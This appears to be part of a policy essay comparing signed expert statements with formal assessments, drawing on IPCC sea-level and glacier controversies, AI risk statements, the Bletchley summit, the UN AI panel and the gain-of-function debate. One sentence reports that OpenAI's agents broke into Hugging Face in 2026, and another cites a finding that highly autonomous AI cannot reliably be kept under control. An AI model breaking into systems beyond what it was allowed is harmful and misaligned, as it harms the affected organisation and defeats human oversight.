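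Three language models scored each pair. The main measure, "severity shift", runs from −2 to +2 and shows whether the second text puts more emphasis on the mild or the severe end of a range in the first. For example, a summary that turned "18 to 59 cm" into "up to 59 cm" should score above zero. The other measures cover whether the second text drops words such as "likely" and whether it uses emissions scenarios selectively.

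Summaries leaned toward the severe end in all six assessments. Pielke reports in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the shift was between 4% and 13% of the maximum possible, with the peak in 2007. Newspapers added another 5% to 9%. A 13% shift is an average score of 0.26, as if about a quarter of the claims moved up one step and the rest did not change. Galiani and colleagues therefore found a change of emphasis rather than invented results, since the claims remained within the IPCC's accepted ranges.

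A shift in emphasis can be the right choice. If damage grows with the square of the water's height, 59 cm does nearly 11 times as much damage as 18 cm, so someone planning a sea wall needs to hear more about the upper end. But such emphasis can be hard to interpret, because the 2021 range for sea level, 28 to 101 cm, runs from low emissions to very high ones. Emphasizing 101 cm may mean expecting the ice to melt quickly or expecting people to burn a great deal of coal. Pielke points out that some of the effect of scenario choice is hidden in the severity score for this reason.

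The scoring is another possible source of error. The doctoral thesis *Climate in the Machine* found that language models tend to exaggerate the effects of climate change compared with expert consensus. *ClimateX* (2023) tested how well models could identify the level of confidence IPCC authors had given a statement, and the best model was right less than half the time. Galiani and colleagues used newer models, and comparing two texts should cancel some of the exaggeration. All three models gave the same direction, but they learned from much the same text and could share a bias. A simple check would be to present each pair in reverse order, which should flip the sign of the score.

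Even if the scores are right, they don't show whether authors or governments are responsible. Somebody could find out by scoring the published drafts as well.

Commentators have already claimed more than the study supports. Pielke calls the findings preliminary, but also says they comprehensively refute the idea that scientists "purposely underplay" their results. Brysse and colleagues, however, described the bias as unintended. The Spectator Australia presented the working paper as peer-reviewed research. A proper reply from the IPCC's authors would be more useful than either commentary, especially if they marked a random sample of the pairs by hand.

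### The Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's best-known error also overstated the risk. The Asia chapter of its 2007 report on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or sooner, if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The source was a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine interview. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that its standards of evidence had not been properly applied.

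In *An Open Letter from Scientists in the United States* (2010), the signatories replied that a "handful of mis-statements" among hundreds of unchallenged ones did not undermine the main conclusions. That was true, but it didn't explain how the glacier claim had survived review. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to investigate the IPCC's procedures. The council found that people had questioned the glacier passage before publication and that its authors had not dealt with their comments adequately. It also criticised the summary on impacts for expressing high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them. It recommended giving review editors more authority, flagging unpublished sources and adopting a policy on conflicts of interest.

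The 2035 date was in a chapter, not the summary, so delegates never discussed it line by line. It was also in the volume on impacts, where evidence is patchier than in physics. Brysse and colleagues draw mainly on the physical science volume, so their finding may not apply to the others.

The aftermath does support their explanation of why scientists are cautious. An overstatement in one paragraph led to an international inquiry, while a sea-level range that many people misread as reassuring led to an exchange of letters in a journal. The comparison is a little unfair, since the glacier date was a plain mistake and the sea-level authors had printed a warning. Still, an author deciding how boldly to write would probably notice that the overstatement drew the stronger response.

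### How both findings can be true

Brysse and colleagues mostly study what gets into an assessment, while Galiani and colleagues mostly study what gets from the technical summary into the shorter one. Suppose that experts privately expect between 20 and 120 cm of sea-level rise, but can agree only on the processes that produce 20 to 60 cm. Their assessment gives the narrower range, and the summary's writers emphasize the 60 cm figure. The summary then leans toward the severe end of the assessment, yet its highest figure is half the highest rise the experts expect.

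Something close to this happened in 2007. A newspaper that printed only "59 cm" was quoting the most severe figure in the table. Rahmstorf thought that ice flow could add 20 cm or more, and that another 15 cm or so was missing because the sea-level range did not cover the hottest part of the temperature range printed beside it. Those additions bring the total to about 94 cm, and he did not think anyone could rule out a rise of more than a metre. Under the scoring method, the newspaper's story would have counted as exaggerated even though it understated the risk. The summaries' severity score also peaked in the 2007 report, which is the standard example of least drama.

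The two findings do suggest conflicting motives. If scientists avoided drama in everything they wrote, their summaries would favor the milder findings in the technical text, and they don't. More likely, scientists require strong evidence before they include a frightening result, then feel free to emphasize it. The research can also be skewed before an assessment begins. Pielke argues that researchers have relied too much on a scenario with implausibly high emissions, which would make the literature overstate likely warming even if the missing ice processes made it understate sea-level rise. Nobody has measured all these effects on one scale, so no one can say whether the final text overstates or understates the risk overall.

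Observers can do even less to test assessments of AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios and no agreement on which methods are best. Severity scoring needs a range with a lower and an upper bound, so until AI assessments contain more numbers, the best available check is to poll their authors privately.

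### Whether an assessment should seek consensus

The sea-level dispute also raised the question of whether the IPCC should aim for agreement at all. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that agreement that climate change was real had once been essential, but that governments now had a greater need for "a full exploration of uncertainty". In the passages reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they warned that both policymakers and scientists become anchored to the numbers in a summary. They wanted expert elicitation for the ice sheets, and short reports by small, possibly competing groups.

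Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* summarizes a more general argument by the philosopher John Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore that a group that has to agree will protect its authority by declaring agreement too early. In their view, experts' authority rests on the integrity of the process by which they reached their position. Others in Hulme's account add that publishing minority views would strengthen this authority, since readers could see that dissenters had been heard; people obey court decisions, for example, even when the judges are split.

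The case for speaking with one voice is that opponents of action will exploit any sign of disagreement. In *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) describe how the United Kingdom argued in early negotiations over acid rain and North Sea pollution that the evidence was inconclusive and no action was needed. The agreements on both problems later became more effective, and they think growing scientific consensus probably helped. However, a single credible dissenter can undermine experts who claim unanimity, but not those who report a large majority.

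Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group behind the 2007 range, and her colleagues rejected the criticism in their letter *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They said it was misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had made the authors understate the risk, and pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that "numbers are powerful" and that readers often ignore qualifications. Solomon was right that the warnings were in the text, but the newspaper coverage had already shown that Oppenheimer was right about what people would read.

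Speaking jointly did little to prevent selective quotation here, because people quoted the agreed table without the agreed warning beneath it. Open disagreement, in a sentence such as "at least this much, and some of us think a metre more", would also have been little use to anyone who wanted to delay. The sea-level authors all accepted that the sea was rising and disagreed about how much the ice might add, whereas the argument in the acid rain negotiations was over whether there was enough evidence to act.

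The sea-level case does not show that seeking consensus is a mistake. Hulme cites three conditions under which agreement is a good sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence converge, and the experts come from varied backgrounds. The evidence clearly converged for the expansion of warming water, but not for the ice sheets, where models predicted a gain of ice and satellites measured a loss. The authors were therefore right to agree on the first and admit that they could not agree on the second, but they were wrong to print the part they agreed on in a form that looked like the total.

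They could have avoided this by calling the range a probable lower bound or by adopting the German proposal, neither of which required them to settle their scientific differences. Naming the rival estimates would have taken more courage. Several scientists who wrote the 2013 sea-level chapter later said they still had low confidence in projections based on expert elicitation. A panel that distrusts a number has a fair reason to keep it out of its headline, but it can still print the number elsewhere and explain the distrust, as the IPCC did with its 2 m warning in 2021.

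## Tracing the effect on policy and public opinion

A document's leaning towards alarm or reassurance matters little if nobody in government uses it. Campaigners and scientists often claim that a particular text changed policy, but this is hard to check because politicians read many documents and tend to cite the ones that support what they already planned to do.

### A ladder of evidence

"It influenced policy" can mean anything from a newspaper story to a new law. The table lists the evidence roughly from easiest to hardest to find.

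| Evidence | What to look for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Media attention | News stories that name the document | Famous signatories |
| Quotation by officials | The document's words in a speech or official paper | The speaker had already chosen the policy and wanted support for it |
| Use in negotiations | Delegates citing a finding for or against a draft | They would have taken the same position anyway |
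| Use in law or courts | A citation in a statute, regulatory guidance or judgment | Drafters added references to a settled text |
| A changed decision | Signs that the decision would have gone differently without the document | Other events at the same time |

People can rarely show that a statement or assessment changed a decision, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Suppose a government had a 60% chance of passing a law and a statement raised it to 70%. If the law passes, the chance that the statement made the difference is only one in seven, but its organisers will want to take credit whenever the law passes. Officials who know what decided the matter may not reveal it, and British governments normally keep cabinet papers closed for 20 years.

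The two reasonable substitutes are a plan that officials recorded before the document came out and changed afterwards, and a decision by people who have to publish their reasons, such as judges.

### From 22 words to Bletchley

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk quickly drew press coverage, and officials soon quoted it. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the whole one-sentence statement in her State of the Union address that September. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did the same in a speech six days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It is less clear whether the statement influenced the summit itself.

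| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament, responding to the pause letter, call for a global summit on AI |
| 24 April | The UK government announces £100 million for an AI taskforce |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; the official account mentions "existential threats" |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety releases the statement |
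| 7 June | The UK announces that it will host a summit |
| 13 September | Von der Leyen quotes the statement |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the statement |
| 1 November | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration |

Earlier events suggest that the statement did not prompt the UK summit, which the government announced eight days later. Sunak had discussed existential threats with three of the most prominent signatories six days before the statement came out, his government had already put money into the subject, and in April others had proposed a summit. Officials had probably started planning before the statement was published on 30 May.

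The statement more plausibly affected what politicians felt able to say. A prime minister who raises human extinction on his own authority risks looking odd, but Sunak could attribute the worry to hundreds of experts. The organisers had hoped that common knowledge of the experts' concern would have this effect, although nobody can show that Sunak would otherwise have kept quiet.

He also accepted less than the signatories had asked for. He told his audience that this was not a risk to be "losing sleep over" yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. In their declaration at the summit, governments acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the word "extinction".

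Both leaders quoted the sentence in speeches that also proposed a scientific body for AI similar to the IPCC. Sunak's proposal became the *International AI Safety Report*. In both speeches, the sentence helped make the case for an assessment, which the signatories hadn't asked for.

### What the two demands led to

The pause letter failed in its main aim, since no leading company stopped training, but it did better with legislators. Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded to it. They thought parts of the letter were alarmist, but they shared some of its concerns and asked the American and European presidents to convene a summit.

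thezvi's complaint that the letter became a source of mockery is one version of a common claim that it provoked a backlash. It certainly provoked criticism. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harms of existing systems. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun held an online discussion to argue against a pause.

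A backlash in the stronger sense would mean policy ended up further from what the signatories wanted than if they had said nothing. The timing makes this unlikely. In the about seven months after the letter, the UK called its summit and President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The American turn against regulation came in January 2025, with a new president who had many other reasons for it. In polls in the spring of 2023, more Americans supported a pause than opposed one. The letter may still have reduced its signatories' credibility within the industry, the damage thezvi was best placed to see.

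The 2025 superintelligence statement is easier to trace to a written proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites the statement and describes how such a prohibition, which might last decades, could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors runs above 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one.

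Dean Ball had complained that this detail was missing, and it partly supports his criticism. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as their limit allows. People who signed a call to prohibit superintelligence might be surprised that the prohibition could rule out training such a model again. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also admit that their plan would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

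The statement probably did not cause this work. All the listed authors belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had wanted a halt for years, and the full draft agreement came out in November 2025, only weeks after the statement. The statement did give them public support to cite. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Governments have since moved a little in this direction. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, and a day after the UN panel's first brief. It is impossible to tell from the timing which of these influenced the leaders,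 but a break-in seems more likely than a text to persuade a head of government.

Searching official documents for a campaign's vocabulary can also mislead. A week after that call, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Counting the accord as uptake of the 2025 statement would therefore be a mistake.

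### Climate assessments and the governments that ordered them

The IPCC's First Assessment is a standard example of science leading to a treaty, and the timing is consistent with this. The IPCC finished it in August 1990, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations that December, and governments agreed on the text of the UN climate convention in May 1992.

But the General Assembly had asked the IPCC to consider elements of a possible convention in the December 1988 resolution that endorsed the new panel. Governments therefore had a treaty in mind before the scientists had written anything, and this influenced how they acted at the chaotic 1990 session on the combined findings. *The Politics of Approval* reports that the American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty and the Soviet delegation wanted possible benefits to agriculture highlighted. Brazil's delegates brought a new study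 to contest what the draft said about deforestation.

The scientists' figures had little visible effect on what governments promised. The IPCC had calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%. The convention set developed countries only a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000. The assessment probably made it easier to agree that there was a problem, and perhaps sped up the talks.

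A 2007 IPCC chapter included a table, later nicknamed the "Bali Box", that divided the burden of cutting emissions between developed and developing countries. To meet one ambitious climate goal, developed countries would have to cut emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. Negotiators discussed the table at that year's climate conference in Bali and rejected its approach.

In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the campaign group Urgenda, for the government to cut emissions by at least 25% by 2020. That figure was the bottom of a range that came from an IPCC chapter rather than an approved summary. The government had been aiming for about 20%, and it closed a coal-fired power station early to help comply. The case is unusually good evidence that an assessment helped change a decision, because the judges had to explain their reasoning and the government's earlier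 plans were on record. The judges also took into account that the Netherlands had once aimed for a 30% cut, so the IPCC was not the only influence.

The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C shows how policy and science can influence each other. Small island states had fought for the 1.5 °C goal, and governments agreed to pursue it in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Scientists had paid it little attention until then. Governments invited the IPCC to report on the goal, and researchers produced the studies the report needed. The report then made 1.5 °C a respectable target for both research and negotiation. *The Politics of Approval* calls this the clearest example of ideas passing back and forth between the IPCC and the climate talks.

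In 1997, for political and economic reasons, governments gave countries credit in the Kyoto Protocol for carbon stored in trees and soil. In June 1998 they asked the IPCC to assess the science, and its report in 2000 supplied the methods for carrying out their decision.

Reports that governments request are therefore weak evidence that science set the goal, but they can still be informative, because governments do not choose the findings. *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* could have concluded that 1.5 °C was hardly better than 2 °C, or that it was no longer achievable. It found instead that 70–90% of tropical coral reefs would be lost at 1.5 °C and more than 99% at 2 °C, and that meeting the lower limit would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050.

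National net-zero targets followed, and the best before-and-after comparison is Britain. In 2016 its Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, recommended against setting a new target yet. In April 2018 a minister announced that the government would ask the committee again once the IPCC's report was out, and it did so in October, a week after publication. The committee recommended net zero by 2050, and in June 2019 Parliament made that the legal target, replacing an 80% cut.

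So ministers had planned to reconsider before they could have known the report's conclusions. The report probably affected the date they chose more than their willingness to act, and the committee also considered the falling cost of clean technology. The link between the report and national targets is weaker in other countries. Sweden passed a law in 2017, before the report was published, that set a target of net zero by 2045. China later chose 2060 and India 2070, so governments treated the IPCC's date as a reference point they did not have to meet.

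### What governments did with the AI assessments

Governments also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, but it is harder to find decisions that depended on it. The first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The summit's joint statement was mostly about access, inclusion and sustainability, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

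California offers more promising evidence of influence. An expert group commissioned by the governor cited the first edition of the safety report in its own June 2025 report on frontier AI. Legislators drew on the group's report for a law passed that September, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This counts as indirect use in law, though the safety report was one of a great many sources. Bengio also chaired a group that helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but outsiders could not separate his influence from the safety report's.

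More often, governments pass the findings on. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page the department has since updated for the second edition, presents the report as information for policymakers and names the country's representative on the report's advisory panel. The department notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. It then draws a sensible conclusion of its own from the report's three paths to 2030, which is that developers and policymakers need better risk management.

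Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back the final version of the 2026 edition, though American officials had commented on earlier versions. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general. The lack of American backing matters for uptake because most leading AI companies are American, and officials in Washington cannot be held to a document their government never endorsed.

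The UN panel's report had a more prominent launch. On 1 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres announced that it was going to every government and told them "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). This advice was his own, as the panel had deliberately made no recommendations. In UN News' *‘The science is here’*, Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, called the findings on unequal access "independently verified", although the panel had described no outside review. Officials who quote a report may therefore not describe it accurately.

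The following week the panel presented its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where 163 countries sent delegations. The United Nations describes the presentation as a common evidence base for the discussions. Nobody negotiated a text, by design, and the meeting led only to a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", whose wording is in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

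- AI holds great promise, if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Unequal computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

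None of the four mentions the panel's most alarming finding, that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI. The wording about capacity and access resembles the panel's point that the gap between countries comes from their capacity to shape AI as well as their access to it, but the dates make it unlikely that the wording came from the panel's report. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments had already put capacity-building first in the consultations before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first. Written submissions closed two months before the panel published.

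The co-chairs may also have overstated how far countries agreed. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared delegations' statements and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in those of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The recurring theme was access to the technology. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

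There are some signs that the reports mattered. The EU's representative in Geneva stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, although the American delegate, a White House adviser, talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. At a private meeting two weeks later, AI policy specialists saw growing agreement on the risks across international forums and partly credited the two assessments. Tanner and colleagues do not identify the participants because the meeting's rules kept remarks anonymous, and people who work with such reports are likely to think well of them.

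A proper test of whether the panel's findings influence governments is due in 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the next co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" of priorities, ahead of a UN review that September. Unlike in Geneva, delegates will have a text to negotiate, and anyone can check whether they use the panel's findings when they argue over it. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the same research centre, warns that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the minimum that every country will accept.

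### What members of parliament knew

Even a widely reported finding may not reach legislators. The IPCC concluded in its 2022 mitigation report that global greenhouse gas emissions had to peak by 2025 to keep warming to 1.5 °C. The BBC, the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian* and the *Economist* covered it. In *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, Kenny and Geese (2025) tested how many people knew of the finding.

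In September and October 2023, the polling company Savanta asked 100 members of the House of Commons to read a sentence about the IPCC and then choose a peak year from six options, at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2050. Late that year, 2,002 members of the British public answered the same question.

| | Chose 2025 (correct) | Chose 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| All MPs | Just under 15% | – |
| British public | Just under 15% | – |
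| Labour MPs | 27% | – |
| Labour voters | 20% | – |
| Conservative MPs | 8.5% | 21% |
| Conservative voters | 8.5% | 26% |

Just over 30% of each full sample chose 2030, and about a third thought emissions need not peak until 2040 or later. People choosing at random among six options would be right 17% of the time, so the MPs did no better than chance. Some who chose 2050 may have been thinking of Britain's net-zero date, in which case the net-zero message had got through but had obscured the more urgent one about when emissions must peak.

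The party difference among MPs is based on very few people. If the sample matched the make-up of the Commons, about eight Labour members and five Conservatives gave the right answer. The public samples are larger and show a similar divide.

Kenny and Geese also surveyed the public in Canada, Chile and Germany. Of the three, Germany had the smallest share of people who knew the answer, at 10%. Younger people came closer to the answer in all four countries. People who worried more about climate change and those less inclined to believe in conspiracies also came closer, except in Chile.

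These results cover only one finding, and someone can support rapid cuts without knowing the date. Savanta also did not survey ministers, who cannot publicly depart from government policy, so the survey missed the people with the most power over climate policy. Parliament had passed the net-zero law on the advice of a specialist committee, which shows that a country can act on an assessment that most of its legislators have not absorbed. But MPs who think there are decades to spare are less likely to notice when a government falls behind. Kenny and Geese suggest that this may be one reason Britain is off track for its 2030 target.

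### Experiments on public opinion

Signed statements and assessments both rely on the idea that people will change their minds once they learn that experts agree. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested this idea with 10,527 online participants in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and others also read about scientists' agreement that it is a crisis.

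The table gives the effects of the basic message in standard deviations. The last column converts each effect into the share of the comparison group that the average reader of the message would score above, where 50% means no effect.

| Outcome | Effect | Share overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief in climate change (several measures) | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52–54% |
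| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found | – |

People readily learned from the message what scientists think, but their own views barely changed. The effect on worry was small enough to be chance. Adding a line about a crisis made no further difference. The message had a larger effect on people who started with a poorer idea of the consensus, including those on the right and those who distrusted climate scientists, so it did not polarise opinion.

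An earlier review by van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change and other contested subjects. It found a similar gap between the average effect on perceived consensus (0.55) and the average effect on people's own factual beliefs (0.12). Most of these experiments tested a single message. Years of repetition might have a larger effect, or people might stop listening.

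Campaigners on AI also have no consensus figure to quote like the 97% for climate. Field's survey found AI researchers far more divided than climate scientists, so an accurate message about their views probably won't work as well as the climate message did.

Critics of the 2023 statement worried that talk of extinction would distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

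That is good evidence against the claim as it applies to the public, at least after a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a two-day summit has room for only so many sessions, while a survey respondent can worry about two things at once. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the agenda favoured speculative dangers over the harms people already faced. Testing their claim would require comparing how officials spent their time and budgets before and after the extinction warnings.

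## Choosing one form or combining the two

When Rishi Sunak quoted the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, its single sentence gave him a reason to raise the subject, but he still needed an assessment of how large the danger was. Organisers can usually work out in advance whether a document has to draw attention to a risk or estimate its size.

### Four questions to answer before drafting

The choice depends largely on what the audience lacks. An official who has never heard of a danger, or would feel foolish raising it, has no reason to pay attention, and a signed statement is the easiest way to give her one. If she is already worried, another statement adds little, and she needs an assessment of how large the danger is and what affects it. Governments about to negotiate with each other need a text that none of them will reopen, and the main strength of line-by-line approval is that it produces one.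 A useful test is to ask an official what she would do next if she believed the whole document. If she would tell her staff to look into the problem, a statement is enough. If she would ask how much to spend, she needs an assessment. If she could do nothing until other governments agreed, she needs a summary they have approved.

The date of the decision may rule out some of these options. A few people can write and launch a statement in weeks, while an AI assessment with outside review takes about a year and an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. When the decision comes too soon for an assessment, organisers can use a statement to ask for a temporary measure and an assessment that will be finished before the measure ends. If the measure imposes little burden, people with very different estimates of the risk can sign the statement.

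Experts who disagree about facts should write an assessment, which has room for the evidence on each side. When they disagree about values, rival signed statements are more honest, preferably with an account of the facts that both sides accept. Most disputes involve some of both. Experts can tell the two apart by asking whether they would change their position if their opponents' estimates were right. A sceptic who would support a ban if she accepted a campaigner's estimate of the probability of harm disagrees with him about facts, while one who would still oppose it disagrees with him about values.

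Organisers should also consider who could block the document. Nobody can veto a signed statement, although a missing name may weaken it. Any government can block a summary that needs line-by-line approval, as happened with GEO-7 in Nairobi. That risk is worth taking if the government's cooperation is essential and it would rather have a summary than none. Otherwise the experts should publish on their own authority. Companies can't stop a chair from publishing an AI assessment, but they hold much of the data it needs. If they withhold it, a disclosure law may do more good than another report.

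The answers often favour different forms, which is a reason to combine them. In one dispute, biologists issued short statements and followed them much later with a detailed assessment. In another, they published a short warning together with its technical evidence.

### Dangerous viruses: two statements, then a thousand pages

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had safety lapses with anthrax and bird flu, and smallpox samples turned up in a Food and Drug Administration building. These incidents revived an argument about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a microbe so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts.

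On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), with 18 original signatories, published a statement of about 260 words. They wanted experiments that create "potential pandemic pathogens" to be "curtailed" until there was a quantitative and credible assessment of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. Two weeks later 36 scientists replied under the name Scientists for Science, in a text about 100 words longer. They were confident that such research could be safe and thought it essential. They considered well-run laboratories the best defence, "as opposed to limiting the types of experiments that are done".

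The signatories of the reply included Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, the two scientists most closely associated with the disputed experiments. Kawaoka also helped draft it, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*. Their role in the experiments gave both scientists an obvious interest in the outcome and more practical knowledge of the work than most of their critics had.

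The two groups agreed more than they appeared to. Both wanted outside experts to examine the risks, although Scientists for Science doubted that anyone could accurately weigh them against benefits that are often unforeseen. They disagreed mainly about what should happen in the meantime, which depended on who had to prove their case first. This is largely a question of values, so agreeing on every accident statistic would not have settled it.

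The word "curtailed" also obscured a disagreement within the Cambridge group. CIDRAP's reporter took it to mean a halt. But Michael Imperiale, a Michigan microbiologist who signed both statements, had not supported a moratorium, and neither had another Cambridge signer, according to a comment they wrote together in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), so a minister would have been wrong to count their signatures as votes for one.

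On 17 October 2014 the US government announced that it would assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, and paused funding for certain such studies of influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. This was close to what the Cambridge signatories had asked for three months earlier. The National Academies went on to hold public meetings, as Scientists for Science had suggested. The statements probably helped to define the options, but that summer's accidents may have mattered more. According to the minutes of the government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2014), the accidents had prompted the calls for an assessment.

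### What the assessment settled

The government commissioned the assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which delivered about a thousand pages at the end of 2015. According to minutes of the meeting that discussed the results (NSABB, 2016), Gryphon's analysts broke the risk of an accident into three parts: the probability that someone becomes infected, the probability that the outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences if it spreads around the world.

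Data on laboratory accidents were too sparse to estimate the first part well, so the analysts compared the risk from an altered virus with that from a natural strain. If the same laboratory handles both with the same care, the accident rate cancels out of the comparison.

Using this method, the analysts found that an influenza virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. Natural bird flu viruses and coronaviruses did not then spread well enough between people to cause a global outbreak, so making them more transmissible could add a great deal of risk. Making influenza resistant to antiviral drugs would worsen an outbreak only in countries that had stockpiled those drugs. Theft and sabotage deserved as much attention as accidents. The analysts also found a benefit,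 which was that gain-of-function methods were at the time the only effective way to develop enough good seasonal flu vaccine.

The board's working group concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies might need additional oversight. It proposed seven conditions for funding studies in that subset, including that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. People on both sides had been arguing about a category that included routine vaccine work, and the assessment helped separate that work from the experiments that could start a pandemic.

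### What it could not settle

A comparison with a natural strain does not show how dangerous the work is. Suppose an altered virus is ten times as risky as the natural one. The alteration adds 0.009 expected deaths a year if work with the natural strain causes 0.001, and 900 if it causes 100. A funder might reasonably accept the first increase and refuse the second, although the ratio is the same.

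Tom Inglesby, who had signed the Cambridge statement, objected that the summary used the 1918 influenza virus as its benchmark. Because that virus caused one of the worst pandemics in history, an experiment could look acceptable by comparison and still be far too dangerous. He also thought that the benefits were overstated and mostly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research. There is some support for this in what the analysts told David Relman, another Cambridge signatory. They had interviewed scientists who used both gain-of-function and alternative methods, but had received a poor response from those who used only the alternatives.

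Fouchier criticised the assessment from the other direction. He pointed out that nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant viruses, and argued that any absolute estimate was therefore hypothetical. He also said the analysts had ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his. Inglesby and Fouchier were mostly criticising different parts of the work and both could have been right, so criticism from both sides is not good evidence that the assessment was balanced.

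The analysts had also not put risks and benefits into comparable terms. Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech noted that a pandemic would endanger the whole world, while the benefits of the research might not reach everyone. Better accident data would not show how to weigh vaccines for one group against another group's exposure. Outside experts had little time to check even the technical parts. Klotz (2015) had less than a month and commented on only one chapter, in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*.

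The government replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017 and adopted a much stricter policy on 20 July 2026. It will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which the policy defines by seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, combined with the possibility of "significant negative societal consequences" (United States Government, 2026). A single independent body will review projects that might meet the definition, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The policy does not prohibit essential medical products, where Gryphon had found some of the strongest benefits.

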